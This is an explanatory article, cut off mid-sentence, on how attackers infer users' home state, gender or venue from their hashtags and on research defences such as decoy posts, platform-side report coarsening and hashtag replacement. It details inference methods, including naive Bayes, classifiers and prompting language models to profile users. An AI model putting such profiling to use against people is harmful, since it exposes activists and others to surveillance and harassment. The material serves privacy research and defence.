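# Hiding personal attributes on social networks by posting decoy topics

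## How posts reveal what a user has not said

Attribute inference is working out an unstated fact about a person, such as their gender, age, politics or home state, from what they post. It works because people with something in common tend to write about the same things. A Texan who never mentions Texas may still post about the Dallas Cowboys far more than people in other states do, and a stranger with enough data on who posts about what can use those posts to estimate where the person lives.

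One proposed defence is to keep the user's own posts and add decoys. A group at the University of California, Santa Barbara built two systems that do this, LocBorg (2017) and Aegis (2019). They suggest extra topics that fit the user's public image but point to a state or gender other than the user's own. How well this can work depends on who is making the inference and by what method.

### An activist with a state to hide

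Joan, an invented user, lives in New York and campaigns against US immigration policy under her own name. She wants followers to see her politics, since that is why they follow her, but she does not want anyone to learn which state she lives in. *Multifaceted Privacy* (Zakhary, Gupta and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced Aegis, uses "public persona" for the attributes a user is content to show and "sensitive attribute" for one she wants to hide, such as Joan's home state. Each user decides which attributes to hide, so another might advertise her city and hide her ethnicity.

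Joan has switched off geotagging, which attaches coordinates to posts, and connects through Tor, a browser that conceals her internet address. *LocBorg* (Zakhary, Sahin and colleagues, 2017) explains that the content of a user's posts can still reveal their location. For example, a #BlackLivesMatter activist who often posts about events in New York City most probably lives there.

Joan never names a place in her posts. Over a month she uses three hashtags: #NoBanNoWall for her campaign, #signalfailure to complain about late trains, and #rentstrike. Suppose an observer has counted where the people who post each hashtag live. The figures here are made up.

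| Topic | New York | California | Illinois | All other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #NoBanNoWall | 20% | 25% | 10% | 45% |
| #signalfailure | 60% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| #rentstrike | 50% | 25% | 10% | 15% |
| Average | 43% | 20% | 13% | 23% |

Each of the first three rows is a topic distribution, which gives the share of a topic's posters who have each value of an attribute. A topic is a hashtag or keyword that many users post about. An observer who saw only #NoBanNoWall would wrongly guess that Joan lives in California. The topic about late trains suggests New York, but Chicago has late trains too. The average of all three rows gives New York 43%, more than twice the figure for California. That is less than an even chance, so the observer can't be sure where Joan lives, but New York is a usable guess. It will become more certain if her next few hashtags also suggest New York.

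Real hashtags vary greatly in how much they reveal about the people who post them. Zakhary and colleagues sorted a sample of Twitter posts from 2017 into 500 possible combinations of gender, ethnicity and state. For #GiveAway, the most common combination accounted for only 3.94% of the posts. For #cowboys, the most common was White men in Texas, followed by White women in Texas. For #Disney, Asian men in Florida accounted for 33.93%. Florida is unsurprising because Disney World is there, but the rest of that result looks odd. It may reflect a few very busy accounts, or errors by the software that guessed each poster's gender and ethnicity, which would also mislead an observer who relied on these figures.

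### Learning a fact is not the same as learning a name

Privacy researchers distinguish two kinds of leak. *Protecting User Privacy with Social Media Data and Mining* (Beigi, 2020) defines identity disclosure as matching a known person to a record in a released dataset, and private-attribute disclosure as inferring something new about a person from the data. The standard example of identity disclosure is the Netflix Prize, for which Netflix published the film ratings of 500,000 subscribers with the names removed. Researchers then matched users' records to their public IMDb profiles.

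Joan's name is on her account, so nobody needs to work out who she is. Her risk is that someone will infer a fact she has not disclosed. But identifying a user and inferring facts about them are connected, because each makes the other easier. For a user who posts under a pseudonym, an inferred state, age and occupation shorten the list of people it could be.

### Three methods of inference

Joan's example uses topic statistics. The observer collects the public posts on each topic and estimates the gender, ethnicity or state of everyone who wrote them. The observer then averages the resulting distributions over the topics the target has used and picks the value with the largest share. From the target, the method needs only hashtags or keywords, but it also needs a great many posts by other people, some of whom must have disclosed the attribute. For location, Zakhary and colleagues relied on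 users who had left geotagging on, so Joan gains little by switching hers off.

A classifier learns from text by authors whose attributes the observer already knows. Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, used Reddit comments labelled with attributes such as the author's gender, country of origin and personality type. They converted each comment into a list of numbers and trained logistic regression and decision trees, two of the simplest kinds of classifier, on the lists. The classifiers often did better than a naive guess, though that is a low bar. Gender and age were easier to predict than personality, which depended more on context. An observer with a user's whole history can also combine the weak signals from hundreds of comments.

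An observer can give a large language model a user's posts and ask it to infer a personal attribute, without supplying any labelled examples. A prompt in *GraphProfiler* (2026) tells the model to infer one attribute, avoid stereotypes, and answer "Unknown" if the texts do not support an inference. It allows indirect clues, which for age include school and career timelines and the ages of the user's children. A count of hashtags would miss such evidence. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) gave four models 50 tweets per user and had them predict occupations and interests. Google's Gemini did best, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek did worse when the occupational categories were finer. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) found that models could reliably identify users' politics even from conversations that were not explicitly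 political.

### Who does this, and why

Platforms infer what users have not said as part of their business. Zakhary and colleagues describe how Facebook sorted its users into categories such as "Expats", "Away from hometown" and "Politically Liberal", which advertisers used to target their campaigns. Such targeting can also exclude people. The same paper cites a report by the American Civil Liberties Union that Facebook let employers exclude women from seeing job advertisements, and other reports of housing advertisements that discriminated against some ethnic groups.

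*R-Susceptibility*, a 2016 paper by Biega, Gummadi and colleagues, describes less visible users of the technique: an insurer looking for people likely to have certain diseases, a personnel department screening for drug or alcohol problems, and a drug company trying to reach the million Facebook users most likely to suffer from depression. These are scenarios, but the paper also points to reported cases of companies scoring people for credit or insurance and of employers weighing applicants' posts. In each scenario, the adversary ranks everybody and acts on those at the top of the list. It can be wrong about many individuals and still find the exercise worthwhile.

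Location matters more to police and other state agencies. The LocBorg paper cites press reports that police secretly used a service called Geofeedia to monitor where activists were and what they discussed online. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, describes an older case in which US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used social media to follow the campaigns of Migrant Justice, a farm workers' group in Vermont, and to locate members for arrest.

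In a contract document that The Intercept reported on in February 2025, ICE asked for companies that could "geo-locate individuals beyond standard geo-tagging" and supply psychological profiles of people it regards as threats. If the contractor can't fully identify someone, it is to hand over whatever it can find, including a "possible city". The Intercept found the text nearly identical to a 2020 document that had led to a $5.5 million contract. ICE leaves the method to the contractor. The contractor could infer locations from posts, but the document also lists facial recognition and public records, and no choice of hashtags protects anyone against those. The Aegis paper acknowledges this limit and assumes an adversary who has only the content of the posts.

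*UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that ICE had authorised the programme to monitor public posts in real time by December 2026. The article is based on an investigation by the *Christian Science Monitor* and UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center. Contractors may identify users' locations, build psychological profiles and mark posts as positive, neutral or negative towards the agency. These users are not notified.

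The investigation also reports that in June two ICE agents approached Paigelynn Gonyea, a content creator in New York, while she was working at a polling site. They gave her a written warning over a post that identified the agent who had shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. They asked her to take the post down and sign the warning, but she refused. The Department of Homeland Security later alleged that she had published the agent's home address, which she denies, and she has reportedly not been charged. Maxwell does not explain how the agents found her, so the case offers little evidence about inference, but it does help show why a user like Joan might want her location kept out of a file.

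Private individuals can now buy the same kind of help. In May 2025 404 Media's *Developer Builds Tool That Scrapes YouTube Comments* described YouTube-Tools, a website that gathers a person's comments across YouTube and has a language model guess where they live, what languages they speak and their politics. Its developer said it was for police, but anyone with a credit card, an email address and about $20 a month could sign up. 404 Media, as quoted by Slashdot, said it had seen evidence that communities devoted to harassment were using the developer's other tools. The guesses may be wrong, but a harasser may still act on them.

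### Stay silent, change the post, or add to it

Joan could post about fewer topics. Dropping #signalfailure would help, but every topic reveals something about her, including the campaign she is there to promote. She could also post anonymously, but Biega and colleagues observe that someone who uses a new anonymous identity for every post cannot build a reputation as a credible source. A lasting pseudonym does not stop tracking companies from linking accounts across platforms. Deleting posts afterwards is of limited use, since ICE wants its contractors to recover the content of deleted messages.

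A user could change what she writes by replacing a revealing hashtag with a vaguer one or letting software rephrase the sentence. Her message would still be posted, but not quite in her own words. Changing the hashtag is also a problem for a campaigner, because people use it to find her posts.

Joan could instead leave her original posts unchanged and add decoy posts solely to mislead inference. Suppose she writes about an immigration rally under a hashtag with 60% of its posters in Illinois, 10% in New York and 10% in California. Adding this topic to her other three lowers the average for New York to 35% and raises the average for Illinois to 25%. This one decoy cuts New York's lead over the next state from 23 percentage points to 10. Aegis uses this approach, with software to pick the topics. Joan has to write the extra posts, and her followers have to read them.

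### Hiding among k, and hiding among chaff

The approach borrows from two older ideas. One is k-anonymity, which Beigi credits to a 2002 paper by Latanya Sweeney. A table of personal records, such as a hospital's, is k-anonymous if each record is indistinguishable from at least k−1 others on the attributes that could identify someone. The publisher does this by removing values or making them less precise, such as by replacing the age 34 with the range 30 to 39. With k = 5, anyone who looks up a neighbour by age and postcode finds at least five matching records and cannot tell which is hers.

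This protects the neighbour's identity better than it protects facts about her. If all five matching patients have the same disease, the reader learns her diagnosis without knowing which row is hers. A reader with outside knowledge may also be able to rule out some of the five. Posts are also hard to treat as a table, because every word or phrase can act as a column, as Biega and colleagues note, and nobody can say in advance which columns are the identifying ones.

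k-anonymity hides a person among k people, which is not what Joan wants. The Santa Barbara group keeps the number k but tries to hide the true value of an attribute among k values, so that New York looks no more likely than, say, Illinois or California. Designers of location services had already tried something similar, in which a phone sends its real position along with k−1 false ones. In the LocBorg paper, Zakhary and colleagues point out that an observer may still pick out the real position if the k places are not equally plausible.

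The other idea is chaffing and winnowing, a scheme by the cryptographer Ronald Rivest for hiding real messages among false ones. The sender and receiver share a secret in advance. The sender mixes real messages (the wheat) with fakes (the chaff), and the receiver uses the secret to identify and discard the chaff. An eavesdropper without the secret sees only the mixture. Discarding fakes takes the receiver almost no effort, so the sender can use as many as the channel will carry, with any content.

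None of that works on an open feed. Joan cannot share a secret with every follower, and some of her followers may be the people she is hiding from. Any mark that let friends skip the decoys would let an adversary skip them too, so her friends have to see decoys they can tolerate. Posting about #BuildTheWall, a topic strongly linked to Texas, would make Joan seem to live outside New York, but it would also make her followers think she had changed sides. A post about a #NoBanNoWall march in Chicago would also suggest that she lives elsewhere, with much less risk of misrepresenting her views.

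## Twitter's trending topics: inferring attributes from topics alone

Social networks publish lists of trending topics, the words and hashtags that have suddenly become popular. Twitter, now X, also published separate lists for each city, so anyone could see what people in Athens or Boston were talking about. In *Privacy-Preserving Community-Aware Trending Topic Detection in Online Social Media*, Georgiou, El Abbadi and Yan (2017) showed that an outsider can use such lists to work out where individual users live from the topics they mention. All three worked in the Santa Barbara department that later produced LocBorg and Aegis.

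### From a crowd to its members

The attack grew out of an attempt to make trends more interesting. *Extracting Topics with Focused Communities in Multi-dimensional Social Data*, by Georgiou, El Abbadi and Yan, described a program that finds what most of the people posting about a topic have in common. The hashtag #ObamaInThreeWords had only 246 posters, too few for an ordinary list of trends, but most of them were Republican men in the United States aged 19 to 22. Of the 54 people who posted #FreeJustina, a campaign for a teenage girl, 51 were women in Boston who supported the Democrats. Georgiou's 2017 dissertation, *Understanding the Real World through the Analysis of User Behavior and Topics*, reported that crowd workers picked such topics as interesting about 27% more often than topics that were merely popular.

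Marketers would like to have these reports, but they are a problem for the people who posted, because Twitter's search function lists the accounts behind any hashtag. Someone who reads that the posters of #FreeJustina are mostly Democratic women in Boston can search for the hashtag, collect 54 names, and make the same three guesses about each person. All three guesses would be right for 51 of them, though none of the 54 joined a group or filled in a form. A user can decide whether to follow a party's page, but when she uses a hashtag she can't know what a platform will later report about everyone else who used it.

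The program reports a shared trait only if at least a set fraction of the posters have it, which was half in the group's experiments. A report therefore gives only the minimum share of posters with the trait, not the exact share. With a minimum of 50%, an attacker who sees one report can guess any one poster's city with little better than even odds, and has to combine several topics to guess more accurately.

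### Multiplying the evidence

Georgiou and his colleagues assumed an attacker who uses naive Bayes, a standard method for combining evidence. For each possible value of the attribute, the attacker multiplies a starting probability by one factor for each topic:

P(value | topics) ∝ P(value) × P(topic 1 | value) × … × P(topic n | value)

P(value) is the prior, the share of all users who have that value. An attacker can take it from a census or published statistics. Each of the other factors is a likelihood, the probability that someone with that value posts about the topic. The attacker then scales the results to add up to 100%.

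Suppose half of all users are women, and a user has posted about three topics, each with 70% female posters. Because there are as many women as men overall, a woman is 70/30 times as likely as a man to post about each topic, so the attacker can use 0.7 and 0.3 as the factors. The score for "female" is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.1715, and the score for "male" is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0135. The "female" score is 93% of the total, whereas an attacker who averaged the three topics' percentages would get 70%.

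The prior makes a large difference when some values are much more common than others. If 6% of users live in New York, 12% in California and 4% in Illinois, then New York's share of #NoBanNoWall posters (20%) is over three times its share of all users, while California's (25%) is only about twice. Naive Bayes therefore counts the hashtag as stronger evidence for New York than for California, even though more of its posters live in California. With these priors, naive Bayes gives New York a probability of 91% based on Joan's three hashtags, compared with 43% from averaging them.

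Georgiou and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the probability of some value exceeds a threshold, θ, for which they suggest 75% or 85%. At 75%, the attack in the gender example fails after one topic (70%) but succeeds after two (84%). Topics can also offset each other. In an invented example from the paper, Bob posts about a topic with mostly male posters, and the attacker becomes less sure of his gender when he then posts about one with mostly female posters.

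Naive Bayes is called "naive" because it treats topics as independent once the attribute is known. For example, it assumes that Bostonians who post about one topic are no more likely than other Bostonians to post about another. This assumption is often false. Suppose 1% of users live in Boston, and so do half the users who post about #RedSox and half of those who post about the Bruins, the city's hockey team. A user who posts about one of these topics has a 50% probability of living in Boston, and naive Bayes raises this to 99% for a user who posts about both. But if the same sports fans post about both teams, the second topic adds almost no information, and the correct probability is still close to 50%.

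Georgiou argues that the assumption can hold for someone who has posted about many topics, because that person may be the only one who has posted about that combination. This defence is weak because a unique combination can still include many topics that usually go together. Bennett, in *Assessing the Calibration of Naive Bayes’ Posterior Estimates*, gives evidence that the method's probabilities approach zero or one exponentially as a document gets longer, even when the extra words add no new information. The same problem arises as a user's posting history gets longer.

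The Santa Barbara group required a high θ because they knew that naive Bayes is better at picking the most likely value than at estimating how likely it is. A high θ helps only a little, because estimates that grow too fast will pass 85% soon after they pass 75%. This overconfidence also affects how to read their results, because they count any estimate above θ as a privacy violation, whether or not the guess is right.

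### One day of trends in 401 cities

The group's simpler test on Twitter itself involved no multiplication. Twitter published trends for 401 cities. The researchers took topics that were trending in only one city and inferred that the people who had posted about them lived there. In one day they assigned a location to about 300,000 users.

Roughly 35,000 of these users (11.8%) displayed a location publicly. From a sample of them, Georgiou and colleagues estimated that the attack was right 82.33% of the time. They do not give the sample size, so we can't tell how precise that figure is. But a random guess among 401 cities would be right about once in 400 tries, so one local trend clearly reveals a lot about where its posters live. If the same rate held for everyone, the attack would have assigned about 53,000 of the 300,000 users to the wrong city.

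The rate may not hold for the other 88%, the people an attacker would learn something new about. People who display a location behave differently from those who don't. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Geotagging Behavior on Twitter* (2019) found that users with an empty location field were also the least likely to geotag their posts. Users who leave the field empty out of caution may also avoid local topics, which would make the attack less accurate on them, but it might do about as well on users who just never bothered to fill it in. The crawl can't show which reason applies.

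Displayed locations are also an imperfect way to check the attack's guesses. In *Confounds and Consequences in Geotagged Twitter Data* (2015), the location in a user's profile matched the coordinates on their posts in the great majority of cases where both were available. *Designing weighted and multiplex networks for deep learning user geolocation in Twitter* (2021) found weaker agreement. Among users whose profile named one unambiguous city, that city was within 10 km of the one they mostly posted from in 65% of cases, but more than 161 km away in 25%. If a student has moved from Boston to Chicago but still follows Boston news and has never updated her profile, the attack could place her in Boston and the check would count that as a success. An out-of-date profile can also make a correct guess look wrong.

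The 300,000 people had each posted about a topic that was trending in only one city. This method suits an adversary who wants a long list of people in Boston and doesn't much mind who they are. An adversary looking for Joan in particular would have to wait until she posted about such a topic, such as #signalfailure on a day when it was trending only in New York.

### θ-CATT: coarser reports from the platform

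One of the group's two defences, θ-CATT, changes what the platform publishes. It adds a privacy check to CATT ("community-aware trending topics"), the original program for reporting what a topic's posters have in common. Before the platform publishes a new batch of trends, θ-CATT runs the naive Bayes attack on every user who posted about them, taking into account the trends already reported. If any estimate would exceed θ, it makes some of the reports less specific.

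For example, CATT linked #OscarTrial to women in Johannesburg. θ-CATT replaced the city with South Africa, which hid the location of 345 users. Gender has no level between "female" and "any gender", so when θ-CATT had to generalise it for #FreeJustina, it removed gender from the report. It still reported that the posters were Democrats in Boston.

Choosing which reports to change is difficult because the average batch had about 22 topics with sensitive traits, which gives about three million possible combinations. θ-CATT starts with the full reports and generalises one at a time, prioritising changes that lose little information and leave few users exposed. It may miss the best combination, but it took about 40 seconds on a laptop, less than the three to four minutes a new batch took to arrive.

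Georgiou and colleagues tested the program on a 10% sample of all tweets from 39 days in April and May 2014, with θ set at 70%. They measured a report's usefulness in bits, giving more bits to rarer combinations of traits. A combination that one user in eight has, for example, counts for three bits. An average batch involved 8,162 users. Without protection, its reports contained 43.1 bits and produced 213 violations. θ-CATT eliminated the violations and kept 38.37 bits, a loss of 11%. A lower θ protects users better but removes more information. For any θ above 60%, the reports kept at least 73% of their bits.

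Zero violations is the expected result, because the program keeps generalising until its own simulated attacker finds nobody exposed. The simulation is also rough. Suppose half of all users are men, and the platform reports that at least 50% of a topic's posters are men. The paper's formula then gives a poster a 50% chance of being a man and a 25% chance of being a woman, which do not add up to 100%. The error is tiny for cities, since each has a small share of all users, but it could distort the results for gender.

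A larger problem is that the simulated attacker knows only what the platform reports. Georgiou and colleagues assumed that outsiders lack the data to produce such reports themselves. But the attacker in the Aegis paper by Zakhary and colleagues compiles them from public posts, so θ-CATT would not hinder that attacker.

Even against the attacker it was designed for, θ-CATT works only if users trust the platform. To run the check, the platform needs a record of every user's topics and of the attributes they want to hide, including any it has inferred without being told. Users cannot see whether the check is running or what θ is. Zakhary and colleagues call the method "service centric" and, citing the Cambridge Analytica scandal, argue that people cannot depend on social networks to protect their privacy. The LocBorg paper lists the network among the attackers. A platform can also publish what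 it knows. X now shows the country where each account is based, as TechyGeeksHome's *How to Block or Hide X (Twitter) Accounts by Country* (2026) explains.

### Privacy Cyborg: a warning before posting

The other defence does not need the platform's cooperation. *Privacy Cyborg*, by Georgiou, El Abbadi and Yan, presents a program that runs on the user's own computer and carries out the naive Bayes attack on its owner. It can show her what a stranger could infer about her, such as "male 34%, Los Angeles 56%". It also checks each draft post and warns her if publishing it would raise the attack's confidence in any sensitive attribute above a threshold, such as 75%.

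Suppose Joan has posted #NoBanNoWall and #rentstrike. With the priors used earlier, an attacker would give New York a probability of 66%. She then writes a complaint about her train under #signalfailure. The program calculates that the post would raise the probability to 91% and warns her before she publishes it.

Joan no longer has to trust Twitter to protect her, but she does have to trust statistics from an outside server. Her computer cannot work out who posts about every topic, so the server collects tweets and infers the attributes of the people who wrote them. If its statistics are wrong or out of date, so are the warnings. The two-page paper describes a demonstration and does not test whether the warnings are accurate or whether people act on them.

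A warning also limits Joan to publishing the complaint, which reveals her state, or deleting the draft. If she deletes it, New York stays at 66%, and the next hashtag that is popular mainly in New York will probably set off the same warning. The more she has already revealed, the fewer topics she can safely post about. If the estimate has already passed the threshold when she installs the program, she can be alerted, but staying silent will not lower the estimate.

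Posting about another topic might lower an attacker's confidence. Georgiou gives the example of a user whom an attacker places in San Francisco with a probability of 74.9%, just under the threshold. The user then mentions a topic linked to New York, and the probability falls. In the dissertation, this example only explains why θ-CATT could safely report another San Francisco trend later. Georgiou and El Abbadi also co-wrote the LocBorg paper, published in November 2017, which cites the trending-topic attack as a reason for building the system. Zakhary and colleagues kept the idea of a program on the user's machine, but had it suggest topics linked to other places for the user to post about.

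## Tagvisor: replacing the hashtags that give away a place

Privacy Cyborg could warn a user about a draft, but she could only publish it or delete it. *Tagvisor* (Zhang, Humbert and colleagues, 2018) let her change one or two hashtags and publish the rest. Zakhary and colleagues based the attacker in the Aegis paper on the one in *Tagvisor*, and presented decoys as a better defence than changing the post.

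Tagvisor hides the venue from which a user made a particular post, a narrower detail than Joan's home state. The venue can still be sensitive, for example if it is a hospital.

### From six hashtags to a concert hall

An Instagram user tagged a post #music, #musicphotography, #soul, #fujifilm, #thephotoladies and #pancakesandwhiskey. None of these hashtags names a place, but Zhang and colleagues' attack correctly predicted that the user was at the Highline Ballroom, a music venue in New York.

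The attack uses a random forest, a classifier made up of many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes/no tests, such as whether the post includes #soul, that ends in a venue. The forest had 100 trees, and the share of trees that predict a venue is used as that venue's probability. Naive Bayes treats each hashtag as separate evidence, but a tree can learn that two hashtags together are stronger evidence for a venue than they would be if counted separately.

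Zhang and colleagues trained and tested the forest on about 239,000 public Instagram posts from New York, Los Angeles and London, all from the second half of 2015. Each post had a check-in, a public label with the user's location, so the researchers knew the correct location. They tested two attackers, one who had other posts by the target with check-ins and one who had only other people's. For comparison, they measured how often an attacker would be right by always guessing the busiest venue.

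| City | Venues | Busiest venue every time | Attacker without the target's located posts | Attacker with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 498 | 5.3% | 55.6% | 69.7% |
| Los Angeles | 268 | 4.8% | 59.7% | 75.8% |
| London | 141 | 5.1% | 61.7% | 76.1% |

The attacker's accuracy was 14 to 16 percentage points higher when it could use the target's own location-tagged posts. A user who stops checking in today is therefore still easier to locate than one who never checked in, at least while her old check-ins are public. But never checking in is only a partial defence, because even without those posts the attacker was right more than half the time.

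The gain from old posts may be smaller in practice. Zhang and colleagues split the posts at random, not by date, so the attacker could learn from posts the target made after the one under attack, or even on the same evening. The random forest does not use the author's name, so the gain must come from hashtags that the same person repeats at the same places. If the target's habits have changed, her old posts will help less.

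The attack got little information from one hashtag and much more from two, and it worked best with around seven. Beyond that, an attacker without the target's posts did worse because the extra hashtags acted as accidental decoys and confused the classifier. They made little difference to an attacker who had the target's other posts, which suggests that adding noise may not do much to protect an established account.

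Instagram has since cut its limit from 30 hashtags per post to five, as Business Today's *No more 'hashtag stuffing'* (2025) reported. A post can no longer have seven hashtags, but two to five are enough to make the attack useful.

### The smallest change that misleads the classifier

Tagvisor runs on the user's own device, with a copy of the classifier. When she drafts a post, the program checks whether the classifier would predict her true venue. If it would not, her hashtags go out unchanged. If it would, the program looks for a new set of hashtags, H′, to replace the original set, H:

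minimise Δ(H, H′) subject to LP(H′) ≥ α

Δ is the loss of meaning, LP is the level of location privacy, and α is the lowest level of privacy the user will accept. In the main test of the defence, α was 1, and LP was 1 if the classifier's top prediction was wrong and 0 if it was right. The program therefore had to find the set of hashtags closest in meaning to the original that made the classifier predict the wrong location.

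Tagvisor measures meaning with word2vec, a small neural network that turns each hashtag into a list of numbers (100 here). Word2vec learns each hashtag's numbers from the other hashtags that appear alongside it, so #travel and #tourist get similar lists. Tagvisor averages the lists for all the hashtags in a post, and Δ is the straight-line distance between the averages before and after the change.

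Replacing one of a post's n hashtags moves the average by 1/n of the distance between the old hashtag and the new one. The same replacement therefore moves the average two and a half times as far in a post with two hashtags as in a post with five. Because of Instagram's new limit, each replacement now moves the average further for people who used to post ten or twenty hashtags.

Tagvisor can change a post in three ways:

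- **Hiding** deletes a hashtag. In the Highline Ballroom post, it might remove #pancakesandwhiskey.
- **Replacement** swaps a hashtag for one of the two closest to it in meaning. It might turn #soul into #jazz, for example.
- **Generalisation** swaps the name of a venue for its category on Foursquare, a location service. Harrods becomes "department store" or, more broadly, "shop". Hashtags such as #love have no category, so it often has nothing to work on.

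When the program could choose freely, replacement gave the best solution for 85% of posts, hiding for 14% and generalisation for 1%. With replacement, 90% of the altered hashtag sets were within a distance of 3 from the originals. The distance covering 90% was about 6 for each of the other methods and 11 for pairs of unrelated posts. These distances have no natural unit, and Zhang and colleagues left for future work the question of whether users would accept the suggestions.

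The search can be slow because a post with ten hashtags, each with two possible replacements, has 59,048 altered versions. Allowing at most two hashtags to be replaced reduces this to 200. With that limit, Tagvisor took about a second on a laptop and preserved almost as much meaning as with an unlimited search.

In New York, the attacker who had the target's located posts started at 69.7% accuracy. Changing at most one hashtag per post reduced this to 21%, and changing at most two reduced it to 3.8%.

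### What 3.8% measures

Even if the hashtags revealed nothing, an attacker could be right 5.3% of the time by always guessing the busiest venue. The measured accuracy was lower, at 3.8%, because the program looks for hashtags that make one particular classifier wrong, and the researchers then tested that same classifier. The 3.8% it still got right are posts for which no permitted change worked. There were zero violations in the θ-CATT test for a similar reason.

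An attacker who knows that someone uses Tagvisor could cross off the classifier's first choice and take the second. The first choice is almost certainly wrong, because every post she publishes has passed the program's check, whether or not it needed changing. Suppose the forest gives the true venue, the Highline Ballroom, a probability of 40% and another club 30%, and a new hashtag changes these to 34% and 35%. The post now passes, but once the attacker crosses off the other club, the Highline Ballroom is at the top again. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the true venue came second.

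A stricter rule would help, and the formula allows for one. LP can be the total probability of all the wrong venues, so setting α to 0.9 would leave the true venue with a probability of at most 10%. LP can also be the expected distance in kilometres between the predicted venue and the true one. Measuring distance would matter to Joan, because the rule in the main test counts a wrong guess two doors away as a success, even though that guess would not hide that she is in New York.

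### Can an attacker learn from altered posts?

Zhang and colleagues concluded that an attacker could not improve the classifier by studying posts that Tagvisor had altered. A classifier learns from posts with known locations, and people use Tagvisor because they do not want to share theirs. An attacker could label the posts with the classifier's own predictions, but that would add no information. *An analysis of Privacy and Group Fairness issues* (Rahman, 2023), a thesis by one of Tagvisor's designers, repeats the argument without a new test.

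The argument is right about the posts of Tagvisor's users, but an attacker does not need those. The attacker already has many thousands of posts with check-ins, and can run Tagvisor on them and train a new classifier on the altered hashtags, with the true venues still attached. The program should be easy to get, since it is meant for the public. Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum (2022), in *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy*, argue that designers must always assume an attacker who knows the method and can produce altered examples.

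They tested such an attacker on a tool that replaces each word in a review with a similar one, chosen partly at random. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues, 2025) and *A Systematic Exploration of Text Decomposition and Budget Distribution* (Meisenbacher, Kleinert and Matthes, 2026) report the same comparison for other tools of this kind. In each test, an unaware attacker trained a classifier on the original reviews, while an aware attacker trained one on reviews that had been run through the tool. The IMDb scores run from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), and the others are out of 100.

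| Study | What the attacker infers | Original text | Altered text, unaware attacker | Altered text, aware attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mattern and colleagues, 2022 | Author of an IMDb review | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2025 | Author of a Yelp review | 95.0 | 41.7 | 84.8 |
| Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026 | Author of a Yelp review | 94.4 | 14.6 | 77.5 |
| Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026 | Gender of a Trustpilot reviewer | 72.1 | 44.2 | 56.7 |

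Attackers who knew the tool recovered most of the lost accuracy for authorship and a little under half of it for gender. In the 2026 Yelp test, they could still usually identify the author, even though the changes were so heavy that a classifier's score for telling good reviews from bad ones fell from 87.8 to 48.1, leaving the text close to useless for that purpose.

These results are only an analogy for Tagvisor. A Yelp review, at about 200 words, contains far more evidence about its author than a handful of hashtags does about a venue. But Tagvisor considers only two replacements for each hashtag and, instead of choosing at random, always takes the solution that loses the least meaning, so its changes may be easier to reverse. *On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization* (2024) describes an attack that uses the surrounding words to infer the original of each replaced word. The unchanged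 hashtags in a post could serve the same purpose. An aware attacker would probably do much better than 3.8% against Tagvisor, but finding out how much better would require a test.

More thorough changes may be harder for an attacker to overcome. *TAROT* (2024) found that training on altered texts helped an attacker when words had been replaced with synonyms, but helped less when language models had rewritten the whole text.

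### A different classifier

An attacker might defeat Tagvisor, even without knowing that anyone uses it, by training a different classifier. Zhang and colleagues tested two others on the original posts but did not report how either performed on altered ones. One was about 7% less accurate than the random forest, and the other was only 15% accurate in London. The first classifier might still correctly locate altered posts that the random forest gets wrong, which would make it the better choice for an attacker despite its lower accuracy on ordinary posts.

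Tools that disguise an author's writing style have this problem. One of them, Mutant-X, edits a text until a classifier no longer attributes it to its author. *Avengers Ensemble! Improving Transferability of Authorship Obfuscation* (2021) found that Mutant-X is drastically less effective when the attacker uses a different classifier. The survey *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023) reports that disguises designed to fool several classifiers at once are more likely to work on an unfamiliar one. Tagvisor could also require its changes to fool several classifiers, but it would often have to change the user's hashtags more.

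The attacker could also look at the photo. Zhang and colleagues left images out of their attack, but acknowledge that a person or image-recognition software might sometimes identify the location better from the background. If the photo shows the stage of the Highline Ballroom, replacing #soul with #jazz won't hide the location from someone who recognizes it.

### Giving up one's own words

Zakhary and colleagues object to Tagvisor because users have to alter their posts and so give up their own words.

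Their example, a Twitter user who has to change #WillisTower (a Chicago skyscraper) to #Chicago, does not describe Tagvisor well. Its designers tested it on Instagram, its broader hashtags were types of venue, not cities, and it chose generalisation for only 1% of posts. But the objection is stronger against replacement, the method Tagvisor usually chose, because replacement puts a small decoy in the user's own post, under her name. The decoy may be false, such as #jazz on a post from a soul concert, whereas #Chicago is at least true of someone at the Willis Tower.

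Joan would lose a lot if #NoBanNoWall were replaced, because people find her posts through it. Word2vec distance does not measure this loss. It may also fail to detect a replacement that takes the opposite side, because supporters and opponents of a policy often use their hashtags alongside similar words.

Many users would lose much less. Someone who adds six hashtags to a concert photo may not care if one changes. She keeps her photo and caption, and she can reject a suggestion. With Aegis, she would have to write extra posts.

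Decoy posts would not hide the concert hall. If the six hashtags on a photo point to the Highline Ballroom, they still do after the user posts about a march in Chicago. Decoys work better for facts that an attacker estimates from many posts together, such as Joan's home state, because one revealing post matters less if enough of the others point elsewhere.

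## How LocBorg and Aegis choose topics that hide a value among k

Zakhary and colleagues published LocBorg, a design for hiding a user's location with decoy posts, as a "vision paper" without tests. Aegis is a working prototype for Twitter that can also hide other attributes, such as gender. Both run on the user's own computer.

### The user, the topic and the averaging attacker

Aegis stores each user as a vector, a list with one value for each attribute. In an example from Zakhary and colleagues, the user is female, African American, 23, a Democrat and a resident of New York. Some attributes have several levels, such as location, which has city, county, state and country. Gender has one level, and it has only two values because the software that guesses posters' gender offers only two.

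The user first marks each attribute on her list as either sensitive or part of her public persona. Joan's list might be woman, White, Democrat and New York, with only the state marked as sensitive. She could hide her gender too, but she would have to write more decoys.

A topic has the same attributes as a user, but with a distribution for each one instead of a single value.

The averaging attacker is the observer from Joan's first example, who takes the mean of the distributions of all the topics she has posted about. The Aegis paper gives the formula:

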